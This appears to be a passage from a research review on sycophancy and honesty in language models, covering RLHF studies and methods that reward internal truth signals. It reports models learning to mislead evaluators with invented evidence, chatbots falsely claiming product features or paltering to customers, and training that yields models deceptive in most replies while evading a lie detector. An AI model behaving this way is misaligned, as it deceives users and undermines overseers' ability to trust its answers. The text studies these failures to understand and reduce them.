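Small details of a prompt can change how sycophantic a model appears. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) audited SycEval, a benchmark with higher reported sycophancy when a user objects before the model answers than afterwards. On its mathematics questions, the reported rates were 61.75% for objections before the answer and 56.52% for objections after it.

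At the two mildest of SycEval's four levels of pressure, however, the early objection named an answer and the late one did not. The researchers added the missing condition, a late objection that names an answer, so they could measure the effects of naming and timing separately. In percentage points, the changes in how often models gave the user's answer were:

| | Naming an answer | Objecting early instead of late |
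|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free answers | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, free answers | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

Every model was more likely to give an answer when the prompt named it. When this was controlled for, the reported effect of timing reversed in three of the five tests. For Llama's free-form answers, naming an answer added 49.5 points at the mildest level of pressure but only a few points at the two strongest levels, where SycEval's late objection already named one.

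The second flaw concerns the instruction that tells a model how to format its reply. Moving a strict instruction from the user's objection to the original question raised Qwen2.5 3B's rate of giving in to the objection by 19 percentage points, but lowered Qwen3 4B's by 7.8 points on the same 36 questions. The wording also changed slightly, so position may not explain the full effect. When the researchers moved SycEval's own instruction without rewording it in the free-answer test, Llama gave in 5.1 points less often and Qwen3's rate stayed the same.

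A comparison of base and tuned models could go wrong in the same way. If tuning makes a model more responsive to format instructions, the effect of an instruction inside the objection may be mistaken for the effect of social pressure.

### Where current models stand

Sycophancy varies widely among recent models, and the least sycophantic can also be the most resistant to suggestions from a source described as trustworthy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave difficult multiple-choice questions to two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and two from Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In one experiment, a user suggested wrong answers to questions the model had got right and, equally often, right answers to questions it had got wrong. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 78%. When a source described as trustworthy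 made the same suggestions, the rates were 27% and 98%.

Opus 5 therefore resisted many false claims but also rejected many useful corrections. Instructions not to be sycophantic had a similar drawback. They mentioned only the user, but they also made models less responsive to trustworthy sources.

The researchers also tested whether the models were trying to please their audience. They told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answers mostly followed the source. These results are evidence against strategic flattery. They don't rule out that rewards for agreement taught the models to give users' claims too much weight, since a trained habit could persist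 even when the user won't see the answer.

In two small open models, setting 1,000 of their billions of weights to zero greatly reduced sycophancy and left general abilities almost intact. It also made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers selected weights only for their role in following reliable sources, about a third of the original weights were selected again. Repeating the selection for sycophancy gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

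Written reasoning doesn't reliably stop a model from agreeing with falsehoods either. According to *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), reasoning made three Chinese models more likely to move from an uncertain answer to the user's false one. The rate reached 56.1% for Qwen and 39.8% for Doubao. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile directly before the question also raised inappropriate agreement, by seven percentage points across 14 models.

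### When agreement is reasonable

A model should sometimes change its answer when a user disagrees. Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far it should move. If the model favours answer $A$ and the user claims that $B$ is right, then

$$\frac{P(B \mid \text{claim})}{P(A \mid \text{claim})} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid B)}{P(\text{claim} \mid A)}$$

The last factor is how often such a user would name $B$ if $B$ were right, relative to how often they would name it if $A$ were right.

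Suppose the model gives answer $A$ an 80% chance of being right and answer $B$ a 10% chance. An ordinary user who names $B$ half the time when $B$ is right, and a quarter of the time when $A$ is right, doubles the odds of $B$ against $A$. The model should still prefer $A$ by 4 to 1. An expert who names $B$ 95% of the time when $B$ is right, and 1% of the time when $A$ is right, multiplies those odds by 95 instead. The model should then switch to $B$, which would not be sycophantic even if the expert turned out to be wrong.

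By this standard, a claim should shift the log-odds by the same amount however firmly the model holds its answer. Yao and colleagues found something close to this for claims placed before the question. The shift varied by a factor of two or three at most, while the answers' leads grew several times larger. In conversation, the tuned OLMo 2 models adopted a user's alternative on every one of their most firmly held answers, which an ordinary user's unsupported assertion can't justify.

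A user's claim is weak evidence when many people would believe it whether or not it was true, as with popular misconceptions. Suppose 90% of people would say that a falling penny can kill if that were true, and 70% would say so if it were false. Hearing the claim from a user should then multiply the odds that it is true by only about 1.3. A model that weighed users' claims properly would therefore adjust its estimates least for the falsehoods that users are most likely to repeat.

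## What does rewarding approval do when raters cannot check the answer?

Raters who can't tell whether an answer is correct tend to reward answers that sound correct. Rewarding their approval can therefore make a model's wrong answers more convincing without making its answers more accurate, even when the user has stated no opinion for the model to agree with.

Suppose a model is right with probability $c$, and raters accept right answers with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. Its approval rate is

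$$A = c\,t + (1-c)\,f$$

Training can raise $A$ by raising any of the three. If the questions are too hard for the model to get right more often, it can still learn to argue better for whatever answer it gives.

### More convincing but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on reading comprehension and programming. For each reading question, about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, the model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong answer from the original test, then argue for its choice. In programming, a solution counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, about 34 per problem.

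The researchers first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for each task on example answers, then applied RLHF, so their comparison separates the effect of RLHF from that of instruction tuning. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about similar questions and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. It had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' later judgements, close to the 0.63 between evaluators.

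People then judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. The 35 readers had the passage and three minutes per question. The 10 programmers, all university students, had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The results, in percent, were:

| | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors, before RLHF | Evaluators' errors, after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
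|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three experiments. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase.

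We can also work out where the extra approval went. The evaluators' error rate is $E = c(1-t) + (1-c)f$, so

$$A + E = c + 2(1-c)f$$

If $c$ stays the same, the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, $(1-c)f$, rises by half the sum of the changes in $A$ and $E$. For programming, that is $(14.3 + 14.4)/2$, or about 14 points, so essentially all of the extra approval went to wrong programs. For reading with the task-specific reward, the share of answers that were wrong but accepted rose by 10.8 points, while the share that were right and accepted fell by 4.8 points, so evaluators also became worse at recognising right answers.

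Readers used the full three minutes for both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds) than on those written before it (540 seconds), so neither group was being careless.

The starting model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more plausible. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The model's programs also became harder to read but better at passing simple tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them, but its mistake was easy to find because the code was clearer.

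The reward model for the reading task may have been unable to detect invented quotations, because Wen and colleagues list its inputs as the question, the options, the answer and the argument, without the passage. But they also leave the passage out of the language model's inputs, so the list may just be abbreviated.

As a control, the researchers repeated the training with a reward for true correctness. Correctness rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than under the approval rewards. This shows that the training method could improve accuracy when the reward measured it. On the reading task, the arguments became unconvincing because the reward didn't depend on them, and evaluators often chose "unsure". But rewarding correctness requires an answer key, which developers lack for many of the questions that raters can't check.

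The experiment shows that RLHF can make errors more persuasive, but not that the model represented the right answers. It therefore doesn't show that RLHF widens the gap between what a model represents and what it answers. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. On the model trained with RLHF, the probe did little better than guessing. But it had been trained on a pair of examples about whether an assistant is helpful, not on true and false statements. A model of this size may also not have represented that its program would fail.

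### A shop assistant that has the facts

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a case in which the model is given the right answer. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to truth. The model plays an online shop's chatbot, and its prompt lists the price and eight features of each of three products. A customer asks for a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but can't see the list.

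The trained models came from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. The feedback was simulated. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and chose which of two shops' chatbots had given the more satisfying service. The training set had 10,000 of these comparisons. But in all 10 scenarios checked, the simulated customer's preference matched that of most human participants.

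The table gives the percentage of replies in which Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted:

| Feature, according to the prompt | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Not specified | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Absent | 11.8 | 67.9 |

Llama 2 7B changed similarly, with false claims about absent features rising from 18.8% to 70.9%. Yet more than 80% of the replies after RLHF received the top satisfaction rating. *RLHS* instructed the simulated customer to give the lowest score for misleading or incorrect information, but this can't help much if the customer has no way to detect such information.

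Some replies misled customers without saying anything clearly false, which Liang and colleagues call paltering. One customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, and the prompt did not specify the cheapest model's filter type. After RLHF, the chatbot recommended that model, saying it "may" meet the requirement and praising its price, but did not mention that the filter type was unknown. A probe that checked each statement for truth could miss this kind of deception.

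An AI judge found much more paltering after RLHF, but people barely agreed about which replies contained it. Their agreement was 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The counts of false claims about features are therefore the stronger evidence.

### Measuring indifference to truth

To measure how far a model's claims depend on its beliefs, *Machine Bullshit* introduces the Bullshit Index:

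$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives a statement when asked whether it is true, and $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of $p$. $\mu_1$ is the average $p$ for statements the model claims are true, $\mu_0$ is the average for those it claims are false, and $q$ is the share of statements it claims are true. An index near 0 means claims closely follow beliefs, and an index near 1 means the two are unrelated.

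Here are three invented chatbots that have the same beliefs about whether six products have a feature:

| Belief $p$ | Honest chatbot | Generous chatbot | Lying chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.8 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.7 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.3 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.2 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.1 | no | no | yes |
| **Correlation $r$** | 0.96 | 0.58 | −0.96 |
| **Bullshit Index** | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

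For the generous chatbot, $\mu_1 = 0.58$, $\mu_0 = 0.10$, $\sigma_p = 0.31$ and $q = 5/6$, so $r = (0.48/0.31)\sqrt{5/36} = 0.58$. The lying chatbot scores as low as the honest one because a consistent liar's claims depend on the truth as closely as an honest speaker's do.

In the shopping scenarios, RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355), which Liang and colleagues interpret as greater indifference to truth.

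But a higher index doesn't always mean that. The generous chatbot's claims still exactly follow the order of its beliefs, since it claims the feature for the five products it considers most likely to have it. It just has a lower threshold for saying yes. If it said yes to all six, the index would be undefined, because there would be no negative claims to average.

Sensitivity, or $d'$, distinguishes a lower threshold for making a claim from a loss of accuracy. We count claims about present features as hits and claims about absent ones as false alarms. After RLHF, Llama 3 8B's $d'$ fell from about 2.3 to 1.5, and Llama 2 7B's fell from 1.6 to 1.0. Both models lost about a third of their sensitivity, but their claims still depended on the facts.

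If Llama 3 8B had kept its original sensitivity and only lowered its threshold until it claimed 97.8% of the present features, it would have claimed about 37% of the absent ones. It actually claimed 68%. The lower threshold therefore explains nearly half of the increase in false claims, and the rest arose because its claims depended less on whether the features were present.

### Does the model still know?

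After RLHF, the model claimed that features were present much more often even when its measured belief in them was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model becomes more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it.

Liang and colleagues measured that belief by asking the model directly whether the product had the feature and taking the probability of the first token of its reply, not by reading its activations with a probe. They therefore compared two kinds of answer from the same model, and RLHF had changed the weights that produce both. The comparison shows that the model can answer a direct question differently from a customer's question. Truth probes applied before and after RLHF would test more directly whether the model's representation of the facts survived. The researchers acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

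The direct question also allowed only "yes" or "no", although the chatbot could tell a customer that it was uncertain. Neither answer is supported when the prompt doesn't specify whether the product has the feature. The jump from 20.9% to 84.5% therefore shows that the model stopped expressing uncertainty, not that it concealed a fact it represented. The rise in claims about absent features is better evidence for the conclusion, since the prompt stated that the product lacked the feature.

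Even there, the model only had to read the fact from its prompt. Recalling that a falling penny is harmless depends on memory, and training that affects one kind of answer may not affect the other. *RLHS* also reports results outside the shopping task, where the damage was much smaller. On HaluEval, which asks whether a reply contains invented information, RLHF lowered accuracy from 57% to 50% for question answering, from 58% to 51% for summaries, and from 58% to 57% for dialogue. Some of this decline could come from a stronger tendency to answer "yes". On another benchmark, the average score for avoiding hallucinations fell by one point.

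Neither paper states whether the starting Llama models had already been tuned for chat. Their sample replies suggest that they had, since the replies offer help politely and often admit when information is missing. If so, the experiment shows that a fairly honest assistant can become much less honest when developers train it further on one narrow task with customers who can never check its claims. It doesn't compare a base model with an assistant. Ordinary preference data includes many questions that raters can answer, which may be why RLHF can still reduce common misconceptions overall.

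### Feedback after the outcome

One remedy is to ask for the rating later. Suppose a product has a 30% chance of having the feature a customer needs, and the customer gains 1 if it does and loses 1 if it doesn't. If the chatbot admits that the feature is unspecified, the customer buys nothing and gains 0. If it claims that the product has the feature, the customer might become 90% confident and expect to gain $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Customers who rate the answer immediately will favour the unsupported claim. Those who buy the product gain $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ on average, so customers who rate after using it will favour the honest answer.

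*RLHS* uses this idea without waiting for real purchases. The simulated customer makes a decision, a language model simulates the outcome, and the customer gives feedback only after that. Even an imperfect simulation can help, because the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by making the product sound better.

To measure how well customers did, the researchers scored a purchase −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0. Llama 2 7B's simulated customers averaged −0.71 with immediate feedback and 0.18 with feedback after a simulated outcome, or 0.12 when the model simulated the outcomes itself.

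The researchers then had 200 people shop with versions of Llama 3 8B trained in each way:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |

People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots until they learned what they had bought, so a developer could not have used their immediate ratings to tell which one was more honest. Training with later feedback also improved results beyond shopping, raising the average score for avoiding hallucinations from 44% to 50%. A 2026 version of *RLHS* reports the same overall findings, but it comes from the same team, so it is not an independent replication.

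Later feedback can correct only errors that the outcome reveals. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with later feedback presented the $950 one as the only suitable choice. The customer would learn that the purchase had adjustable racks, but not that a cheaper one did too, so the feedback could not penalise the omission.

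Popular misconceptions are even harder, because most people who ask whether a falling penny can kill someone will never see the outcome. A developer could simulate the outcome, but the simulator would need to represent the truth about falling pennies and use it. If it had learned the same myth, it might simulate a death and reward the wrong answer.

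## Can a model be trained on its own internal signals of truth?

Training a model on internal signals of truth can reduce its factual errors, especially on details it has learned unevenly, such as dates in a biography. This training is less reliable for correcting popular misconceptions, because a model can be as confident in a myth as in a fact. Many of the methods that worked also used information from outside the model, such as labelled examples or a fact-checker with web access.

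### From internal signal to reward

If a probe separates true statements from false ones better than a model's answers do, it could provide part of the training signal that raters now give. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) describes training as a third use of internal signals, after detecting errors and steering activations while the model writes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) argues that signals found without human labels might still work when a model has learned to mislead its evaluators.

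Most of these methods follow the same loop. Researchers sample several answers to a question, score each with the internal signal, treat the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one, and train on the pairs. Many use DPO, which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid q)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid q)}\right)$$

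As before, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other one and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. The loss falls when training raises the odds of the preferred answer relative to the other. Other methods use the score as a reward for reinforcement learning. They differ mainly in where the score comes from:

| Signal | How an answer gets its score |
|---|---|
| Consistency | The model answers the same question many times, and more agreement gives a higher score |
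| Estimated knowledge | If the model seems to know the fact, a definite answer beats "I'm not sure", and otherwise the reverse |
| Self-written pairs | The model writes one answer as correct and one as incorrect, and the first is preferred |
| Truth probe | A probe reads how true the answer looks from a model's activations |

### Agreement between repeated answers

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) started with short biographies and medical answers written by Llama 1 7B. GPT-3.5 split each text into single claims and turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" Llama 1 then answered each question 20 times. If 18 of the answers were "cello", the claim scored 0.9, and a text's score was the average over its claims. Ten biographies of one person gave up to 45 preference pairs for DPO.

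As the paper describes it, the score depends on how much the 20 answers agree with each other, not on whether they agree with the claim. A biography that calls Yo-Yo Ma a flautist could therefore also score 0.9 for that claim. The method partly rewards a model for writing about topics on which its answers are consistent.

For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on pairs scored against Wikipedia. The table gives the average number of right and wrong facts in each text for Llama 2 7B:

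| | Biographies, right | Biographies, wrong | Medical, right | Medical, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Trained on consistency | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Trained on Wikipedia checks | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat (RLHF) | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |

Training on consistency removed more than half of the errors in biographies, while the number of correct facts fell by less than one per text. It also left a smaller share of wrong facts than Meta's RLHF did. But the copy trained on checks against Wikipedia did better on every measure, and the paper's headline reductions in error rate, 58% and 40% compared with Llama 2 Chat, are for that copy. In Llama 1, training on consistency increased medical errors from 6.3 to 6.9 per answer.

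The consistency scores for Llama 2 came from Llama 1, so Llama 2 was not strictly learning from its own confidence. An automatic checker produced all the counts in the table. People confirmed a large improvement for the Wikipedia version of Llama 1, but Tian and colleagues report no human check for the consistency version.

Later work has found drawbacks to training only for factuality. *FLAME* (2024) reports that such training makes models worse at following instructions, because it discourages the long, detailed answers that instruction training rewards. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) scored answers with an outside fact-checker and found that DPO made the model's answers much shorter. More accurate answers tended to be shorter, so the model could score higher by leaving things out.

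### Estimating what the model knows

Liang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, tried to reward a model for recognising the limits of its knowledge, a method they called reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF). They first trained probes to predict, from a question alone, whether a model would always answer it correctly or always get it wrong. In most settings, the best probes were right more than 85% of the time.

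They then combined the probe's score with the consistency of the model's answers and two measures of how closely each answer matched a reference answer. The preferred reply was the model's most accurate answer when it seemed able to answer the question, and an expression of uncertainty when it did not. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to guide reinforcement learning. TruthRL later did something similar by rewarding "I don't know" more than a wrong answer.

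The effects on TruthfulQA were small:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 43.7% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 49.1% | 50.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 21.5% | 20.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.5% | 28.3% |
| Ziya-Reader 13B | 34.8% | 37.9% |

The average gain was two points, and most of the individual changes could be due to chance. All five models had already been tuned for chat or reading, so these results don't show what RLKF would do to a base model. The reference answers came from Wikipedia by way of GPT-3.5, so part of the signal came from outside the models.

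*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the same idea to longer texts. It rewards a model for covering verified facts that its base model can express, and for making claims that a reward model rates as within the base model's reliable knowledge. Without the first reward, a model could earn the second by writing very little.

### Answers a model writes as true and false

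In *GRATH*, Chen, Song and Li (2024) skipped the scoring step. They asked Llama 2 7B Chat to write a correct and an incorrect answer to each of a set of science questions. They trained the model on about 1,100 of these pairs with DPO, had the improved model rewrite the correct answers, and then trained it again.

Llama's score on multiple-choice TruthfulQA rose from 30.2% to 54.7%, higher than any of the 70-billion-parameter models in the comparison. Zephyr gained 11.6 points. But when the researchers used the dataset's own right and wrong answers to the same questions, Llama gained only 6.5 points and Zephyr lost 4.2.

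The dataset's correct answers should be at least as accurate as the ones Llama wrote, so accuracy can't explain why Llama's answers worked so much better. Style is one likely reason. The prompt that asked for the pairs contained six example questions from TruthfulQA's standard prompt, and Llama may have copied the way their correct and incorrect answers differ. The original multiple-choice test is known to reward such cues. Chen, Song and Li also found that training worked better when the correct and incorrect answers were further apart in distribution. A test on freely written answers would be more convincing.

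### Finding truth without labels

A probe trained on labelled statements inherits any mistakes in the labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* introduced a way round this, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It presents each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". If the probe gives the two versions probabilities $p_+$ and $p_-$ of being true, its loss is

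$$\big(p_+ - (1 - p_-)\big)^2 + \min(p_+,\, p_-)^2$$

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for contradictory answers. The second term stops the probe from giving both answers a probability of one half.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models* (Macijauskas, 2023), a Cambridge dissertation, turned probes of this kind into reward models. The reward model puts a generated text into a question about whether the text is truthful, appends "yes" to one copy and "no" to another, and feeds the activations for both to a probe, whose output is the reward. With the question template used in the later experiments, a probe trained without labels ranked the true statement above the false one in 66% of random pairs, compared with 84% for a probe trained with labels.

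Reinforcement learning succeeded only when the labelled probe supplied the reward. It made two versions of the chat model Vicuna better at judging whether a passage contains the answer to a question, without making them worse on general tests. But the probe read the activations of another model, UnifiedQA, which had been trained on the data from which this task was built, so Vicuna was learning from a model with more relevant training. The dissertation shows that a probe can work as a reward, but not that a model can correct itself using a probe of its own activations.

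The strongest result without labels now comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their algorithm has a base model label a set of claims as true or false, and searches for the labels $D$ with the highest score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label $y_i$ from the claim $x_i$ and all the other labels. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both labelled true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and $I(D)$. The search starts from eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. The researchers then fine-tuned the base model on the resulting labels.

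On TruthfulQA, the task was to judge whether a given answer was correct. Accuracy for Llama 3.1 70B, depending on the source of the training labels, was:

| Source of the labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA's answer key | 92.0% |
| The base model's own search | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% |

A CCS probe reached only 63.0%. The base model's own labels were almost as useful as the answer key, although without examples its judgements were often no better than guessing. This is some of the best evidence that a model can separate popular misconceptions from the truth before any tuning.

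The TruthfulQA result is not conclusive, because labels can also be easy to predict if they follow the typical wording of the benchmark's true answers. The model may also have seen the benchmark during pretraining, and the researchers could not check the pretraining data. They also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

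### When something else stands out more than truth

Label-free methods find whatever distinction stands out most in a model's activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues showed this by defining the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to discover that preference, and the method did no better than chance.

A more serious problem is that these methods may pick out popular belief instead of truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists human beliefs among the features that may stand out more than truth, though its experiments tested other features. Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem lowered accuracy by more than 10 points for most methods. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly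 every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness.

The experiments used a prompting method that takes less compute than the full search for coherent labels, so the full search might have done better. But when a label-free method finds the wrong feature, the mistake is hard to notice in practice, because people would use these methods mainly where they have no answer key to check against.

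### Why confidence can't correct a misconception

Consistency across samples can signal truth in biographies because a model that hasn't learned someone's birthplace tends to name a different city each time. It can fail for misconceptions because a base model may repeat the penny myth in most of its samples.

An internal signal can correct a misconception only if it ranks the answers differently from the model's own confidence. Suppose a model gives a myth 60% of the time and the truth 40% of the time, and training rewards each answer by its original probability. At the optimum for RLHF with a penalty strength of 0.1, the odds of the myth grow by a factor of $e^{(0.6-0.4)/0.1} \approx 7.4$, and the model repeats it 92% of the time. If the reward comes instead from a truth probe that scores the myth 0.3 and the truth 0.8, the odds of the truth grow by a factor of $e^{5} \approx 148$, and the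 model gives the right answer 99% of the time.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse what happens when the reward changes along with the model. In one standard form of the update, if each answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it, the probabilities of answers $i$ and $j$ change according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i - p_j$$

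Training widens the lead of whichever answer is ahead, and does so faster as the lead grows. Developers can add a bonus that keeps the model trying other answers. Hwang and Hwang prove that if this bonus treats all answers alike, it can keep the right answer among the samples but can't overturn a wrong majority. In a test on maths problems, a bonus for rare answers preserved more correct answers but made the model less accurate on a single try.

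*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a wider group of rewards based on a model's own outputs. These rewards make the answers a model already tends to give even more likely, which helps if the model is usually more confident when it is correct, but otherwise reinforces its errors.

Confidence can also become less informative as training continues. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) describes training runs that rewarded self-certainty, a measure of how far a model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. In two small models, self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on maths problems fell to zero. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that such rewards helped early in training but later raised certainty for both right and wrong programs. A developer could stop training before the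 decline, but would need some problems with known answers to know when to stop.

### A probe trained to imitate a fact-checker

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports the most convincing results so far for a reward based on truth probes. The researchers used the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B to answer questions that call for long factual responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked claims in the answers with web search, and the researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce Gemini's verdicts.

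When a probe flags a claim, Gemma keeps, retracts or corrects it in a separate context. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning rewards those that score well. These probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, not the model being trained.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. That figure includes the best of 32 attempts at each correction, and it breaks down as follows:

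| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer errors unprompted | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer improve the text that follows | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions fix the flagged claims | 13 |

Only the first row measures what training did to the model's ordinary answers. Hedging doesn't explain that result, because the trained model made almost as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6). Most standard test scores barely changed, although one test of general knowledge fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Gemini provided both the training labels and the final marks, so any mistakes Gemini made consistently would not show up in the evaluation, but the researchers also checked samples by hand.

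The probes picked up information that Gemma did not express when asked. Using them to choose among 256 attempts at each correction gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than having Gemma grade its own attempts in words. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with the probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

Gemma's features were therefore an inexpensive substitute for a fact-checker, whose judgments still defined what counted as true. This could help with popular misconceptions, because a checker with web access can supply corrections and the probe can learn which of the model's features match them. Prasad and colleagues did not test misconceptions separately.

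### Lie detectors in preference training

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied when using a lie detector in the training loop makes a model honest. They built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful reply and a reply that contradicts the background. In one example, a company's finance chief asks whether an app has had any problems, and the background describes a problem.

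The researchers used 5% of the data to train a probe to detect the deceptive replies. Simulated raters preferred deceptive replies unless the probe flagged them. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on these preferences, using either DPO on the dataset's replies or GRPO on replies the model generated.

Three conditions favoured honesty:

- **An accurate detector.** With GRPO and a detector that caught 95% of deceptive replies, only 8% of the trained model's replies were deceptive.
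- **Staying close to the starting model.** With a detector that caught about 70%, a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model brought the deception rate down towards zero.
- **Training on fixed replies.** With DPO, the deception rate stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. It was 15% with a detector that caught 82%.

When these conditions did not hold, training could produce a model that was deceptive in more than 85% of its replies and usually passed the detector.

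The results come from a single dataset, and the starting models had already been trained to be honest. A reply counted as deceptive if it contradicted information in the prompt, which is easier to define than a false belief about the world. Cundy and Gleave are unsure whether the safe conditions would hold for much larger models. Detectors tend to be more accurate on larger models, but these models may also need fewer examples to learn which replies pass the detector. Developers also now often use weaker penalties for moving away from the starting model.

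A probe can also supply the kind of sycophancy penalty that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia proposed. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) built such a penalty from a linear probe trained on labelled examples. Cundy and Gleave report that it reduced sycophancy when the system picked the best of several sampled answers. This test is less demanding than reinforcement learning, because the model has no repeated chances to adapt to the probe.

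### Should probes train models or check them?

The case for training with probes is strongest where raters can't judge an answer. If they reward whatever sounds right, a model trained without a probe learns from their mistakes. Cundy and Gleave also expect developers to adopt such methods because they need fewer expensive labels. On that view, it is better to study in public when these methods are safe.

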